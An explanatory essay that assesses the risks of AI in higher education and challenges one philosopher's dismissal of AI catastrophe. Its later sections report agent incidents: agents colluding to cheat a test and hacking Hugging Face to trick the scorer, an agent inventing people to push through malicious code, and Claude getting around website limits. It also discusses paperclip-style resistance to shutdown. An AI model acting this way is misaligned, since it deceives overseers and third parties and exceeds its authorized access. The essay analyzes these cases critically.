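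Daniel Gross, Dror Shvadron and Hansen Zhang looked for AI-generated text in nearly all recent American doctoral dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Weinberg (2026) reports in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* that they found none before 2023 and some in 29% of the dissertations filed in 2026. At Weinberg's request, they also checked philosophy, where the share of dissertations containing AI-generated text rose from 1.3% in 2024 to 7.8% in 2025 and 11.1% in a partial count for 2026.

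The philosophy count included any dissertation if detection software attributed more than 2% of its abstract to AI, so these figures don't mean that AI wrote 29% of the dissertations. AI use was more common among students from non-English-speaking countries, some of whom may only have wanted help with their English. Weinberg, who edits a news site for philosophers, points out that the numbers don't show how students used AI, and he asks whether departments can write and enforce policies that distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

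### What students learn with AI

Whether students lose anything probably depends a good deal on what the AI does for them. In the fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who asked for hints later did about as well as people who had worked without AI, while those who asked for answers did worse.

If writing is similar, a student who submits a chatbot's essay probably learns little from the assignment, while one who asks a chatbot to find weaknesses in her own draft may learn something. Teachers can't easily tell from the finished essay how a student used the chatbot.

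The best-known study of essay writing with AI is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

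The researchers called the long-term harm "cognitive debt", but they had little evidence of long-term effects. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without it and people who had worked without tools used it. Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone, education researchers in Australia, objected that the people without tools had by then practiced unaided writing three times, while the former ChatGPT users were trying it for the first time. Other critics questioned the small sample and the analysis of the brain recordings. The most telling result is the trouble people had quoting their own essays, which suggests that they had barely engaged with them but doesn't show that they had become worse at thinking.

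### From lost assignments to lost apprenticeships

Eisikovits had widened his claim by February 2026. Eisikovits and Burley (2026), in *The greatest risk of AI in higher education isn't cheating*, argue that universities could lose the whole system of practice and mentorship through which beginners become experts. Jacob Burley, a junior research fellow at Eisikovits's center, had set out much of the argument in a white paper the year before. They distinguish three kinds of AI system:

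- Nonautonomous systems help staff with tasks such as reviewing applications or flagging students who might fail. They raise familiar problems of privacy and bias.
- Hybrid systems include tutoring chatbots and writing assistants. A person sets the goal, but often nobody specifies the steps in between. Here Eisikovits and Burley worry about cheating, about who deserves credit or blame, and about cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself.
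- Autonomous agents would carry out research or much of the daily work of teaching by themselves.

Eisikovits and Burley expect the most consequential changes to come from AI agents. Graduate students learn to teach by grading papers and answering questions, and to do research by running other people's experiments. If agents take over this routine work, a university could keep producing courses and publications for years while training fewer people who know how to produce them. Eisikovits and Burley still called truly autonomous technologies "aspirational", but AI has since produced research results with very little human help, which makes their concern more urgent.

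Burley (2025), in *AI Agents in Higher Education*, also supplies some of the evidence about learning that the 2023 essay lacked. Students remember material better if they test themselves on it than if they study it again, and those who repeatedly correct their own writing produce much better drafts. Burley infers that struggle is often an essential part of acquiring a skill. The evidence supports this for memory and writing, but neither finding is about critical thinking as such. The white paper also presents automated teaching more favorably, citing a trial in which an AI tutor outperformed active learning in a classroom and comparing such teaching to an autopilot, which few passengers would want to do without. Burley expects richer universities to keep their mentors while poorer ones automate, so the students with the fewest connections might lose the apprenticeship first.

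The dissertation study gives some support to the broader claim. Among graduates of the same program and year, those whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang suggest that AI may be displacing some of the work through which scientists develop expertise. But a student who has already decided to leave academia has less reason to work hard on her prose, so career plans may explain the AI writing. The study also doesn't show that anyone finished the program less capable.

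How much the loss would matter depends on what a university is for, and Eisikovits and Burley describe two views. On the first, a university exists to produce degrees and knowledge, so it should adopt any system that produces them more efficiently. On the second, mentoring and struggle are valuable in themselves, and it matters what kind of people a university forms. They clearly prefer the second view, though they put the choice to universities as a question.

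Weinberg imagines a dean who holds the first view and asks why the university pays students to spend years on a dissertation that AI could help them finish in months. The dean still has a reason to keep some apprenticeships, because someone has to judge whether the AI's results are any good. But checking might require far fewer experts than universities train now, and fewer still as the systems become more reliable. Eisikovits and Burley need the second view to defend the other apprenticeships, and they would have to persuade people who fund universities mainly for the degrees and discoveries.

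## The dismissal of AI catastrophe and how it has fared

Eisikovits dismisses fears of an AI catastrophe for three reasons. AI has done nothing on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear weapon. It performs specific tasks and can't plan the steps toward a larger goal. And it lacks autonomous access to enough critical infrastructure to do that kind of damage. He takes deepfakes, voice-cloning scams and biased loan decisions seriously but calls them "hardly cataclysmic".

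All three reasons concern what AI could do in 2023. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an online catalog of reasons not to worry, separates doubts about whether AI will be able to destroy the world from doubts about whether it would want to. Eisikovits raises only the first kind. He never argues that a highly capable AI would be harmless, so his dismissal holds only while AI has the limits he describes.

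### Paper clips and a restaurant table

The essay describes two scenarios. In the first, a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI that has to make as many paper clips as possible takes extreme measures, such as destroying factories and causing car accidents, to find raw materials. In the second, an AI that has to get a reservation at a popular restaurant shuts down cellular networks and traffic lights so that nobody else can get the table. Eisikovits calls the paper-clip scenario "and others like it" science fiction.

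His paper-clip maker is milder than the usual one, which is a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh (2024) explains in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that such a system might kill people to stop them from switching it off, or turn their bodies into paper clips. The scenario relies on two ideas, neither of which requires the AI to be malicious. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a brilliant system might have no goal except making paper clips. The second is instrumental convergence, that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, because a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody turns it off.

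The thought experiment is meant to show that a harmless goal can lead to harmful steps, and it doesn't have to be realistic to do that. Eisikovits replies that current software couldn't carry out those steps. That may be a good reason not to fear current software, but it doesn't address either point.

### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons

Eisikovits objects to the Center for AI Safety's comparison by citing death tolls. COVID-19 had killed almost 7 million people, and the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki probably killed more than 200,000. AI has still done nothing comparable. But past harm is weak evidence of how dangerous a technology will be when its abilities are changing. In June 1945, a physicist warning against nuclear weapons could not have pointed to any deaths from them.

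He also holds his own worry to a different standard. He extrapolates from the growing use of algorithms to make decisions and predicts that people will get worse at making them, but he judges the risk of catastrophe only by what AI could do at the time. If he had required a record of serious harm in both cases, he would have had little to say about lost judgment in 2023.

In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that people who want to dismiss a possible catastrophe carry a heavy burden of proof, and that the worse the outcome would be, the surer they need to be that it won't happen. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and proposes that rate as a very crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, but after the Challenger exploded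 in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

The aviation figure is hard to apply because it isn't clear what would count as one flight for AI. It could be training one model, or everyone using every model for a year. Price's general point still applies to Eisikovits. He argues that AI is not dangerous yet, but he would need to show that it is very unlikely to become dangerous.

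An obvious objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) note in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* that Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10–20%. These are personal estimates, and three of the five experts in that article answered no to its question. But when experts are split, we have little reason to be confident that nothing will go wrong.

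### What AI agents did in 2026

The claim that AI can't plan is now false. AI agents, which choose their own steps toward a goal, regularly finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to the *June 2026 progress report* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

Agents have also planned things that nobody wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their most common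 reason for joining was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some agents ended their own attempts in order to gather information for the rest.

This is a lot like the restaurant scenario. The agents had the ordinary goal of passing a test. They decided to cheat, worried that the scorer would notice, and attacked another company to learn more about the scorer. Eisikovits had written that AI was far from being able to work out "goals and subordinate goals" of this kind.

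Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

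The conditions were unusual because AISI had allowed internet access on purpose and switched off filters that normally block misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by legitimate means, although agents sometimes misbehaved with correct instructions too. AISI could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real, but concluded that it had acted to complete its task and that nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone.

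In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that it submitted forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model sent a police department a tip about a homicide that mentioned "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Anthropic considered these incidents less severe than earlier ones and cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

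None of these cases was a catastrophe. No agent took over a power grid or a phone network, and two of the three cases came from hacking tests, where the agents were supposed to break into things. Greenblatt and the other investigators of the Hugging Face attack studied the agents' behavior, not how much they damaged the company's security. So Eisikovits's point about critical infrastructure has held up better than his point about planning. But it is less reassuring than it was, because the agents at OpenAI gained access that nobody had given them, and a system that can do that may not need anyone to connect it to infrastructure such as traffic lights.

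The incidents make "nowhere near" hard to defend, though they don't show that AI will cause a catastrophe. That would take an agent far more capable than any so far, and far less effective resistance than those agents have met. Eisikovits's published critics have said little about this part of his work. Yang, Tsai and Ku all respond instead to the 2022 article on judgment.

### Whether talk of catastrophe hides other harms

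Eisikovits might be wrong about catastrophe and still be right that the subject draws attention away from subtler costs. Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

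People who read the headlines about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and there was no drop in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group of that third experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

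This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. Eisikovits's version is harder to test. The study asked about familiar immediate harms, such as misinformation and job losses, and a slow decline in judgment might be easier to overlook. Reading five headlines also differs from living through several years of coverage. And people can rate every danger on a list highly, while newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time.

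People who still think talk of AI catastrophe is a distraction mostly worry that it distracts institutions. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that such speculation gets in the way of regulating present harms. Warnings of catastrophe have also reached policymakers. In September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety testing to prevent catastrophic harms. Critics of such efforts would prefer a focus on problems like the market power of large technology companies or the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

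These examples show that talk of catastrophe reached politicians, but not that other harms got less attention as a result. The governor rejected the California bill, and a legislature that passes one AI law may become more willing to pass another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the claim that such talk feeds hype and investment. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. To show that the talk is a distraction, someone would need evidence that regulators or funders neglected a present harm because they were busy with a future one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave that possibility open.

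Experts do seem to rank the subtler costs fairly low. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. The category closest to Eisikovits's worry, "overreliance & unsafe use", came eighth when they chose the three risks that most concerned them, and 20th by severity. Weapons and cyberattacks came first among the top concerns, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Perhaps the dramatic risks drew attention away from overreliance, or perhaps the experts considered it and thought it less serious.

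Talk of extinction may not draw much public concern away from the harms Eisikovits describes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilize the public, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. That should encourage Eisikovits, whose subject is closer to those. The fear of catastrophe also helped him by giving him an occasion to write about judgment and serendipity for a large audience.

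### Losing control by depending on AI

Eisikovits ends his essay with T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already used the image in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), but to describe a catastrophe in which humanity goes out with a whimper because of misaligned AI. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* links this scenario to more recent work.

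Catastrophes of this kind fit the standard definition of existential risk. Kasirzadeh quotes Bostrom's 2013 definition, which covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". So Eisikovits can't rule out an existential risk in that sense by observing that the species will survive.

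Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways such a catastrophe might happen. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have left countries fragile. A cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents, markets crash, and governments are too distrusted and divided to respond together.

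She considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is so interconnected that trouble in one region quickly becomes global, as with COVID-19. The pandemic does show how fast a crisis can spread, but the world recovered from it, and she would need more evidence that a collapse caused by AI would be permanent.

Lost judgment is not one of the five problems in Kasirzadeh's story. It is much closer to the center of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, who argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

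1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them, as workers, customers, taxpayers and voters.
2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more kinds of work, competition pushes organizations to hand it both the work and the decisions.
3. Organizations then have less reason to invest in people's abilities or to respond to what they want.
4. This happens in the economy, culture and politics at once, and losses in one area make it harder to resist in the others, until people can no longer reverse the process.

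The second step is close to Eisikovits and Feldman's account of managers whose firms buy software to save labor, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on anyone's judgment declining. Judge Forer was still able to judge after she lost the authority to do so, and something similar could happen to a whole society of sensible people if its institutions no longer needed them. If their judgment also declined, they would find it harder to notice what was happening and to take the decisions back.

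Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues both underestimate how much people would fight back. In their scenarios, each problem makes the next one worse and societies slide toward disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people form movements and change course. The objection also applies to Eisikovits, who describes people losing their abilities without doing much about it. Universities have already brought back handwritten exams, and Anthropic decided to cut web access in response to a problem. But people have to notice a loss before they can resist it, and a gradual decline in judgment is unusually easy to miss.

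More capable AI strengthens this worry. Eisikovits wrote in 2023 that software could only perform specific tasks. If that were so, people would have to keep making the broader judgments themselves, and his warning would apply mainly to narrow decisions such as loans and hiring. But an agent that can plan a project can also decide what it should include and when to give up on part of it. People have much more reason to hand their judgment to such an agent, though how much their own judgment would suffer is uncertain. The ability to plan also undermines his reason for calling catastrophe science fiction.

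The AISI incident connects the two dangers. A maintainer read the malicious code, became suspicious and stopped it despite pressure from people who turned out not to exist. AISI credits human judgment with preventing the worst outcomes, and warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A maintainer who had spent years approving whatever an AI reviewer recommended might have let the code through.
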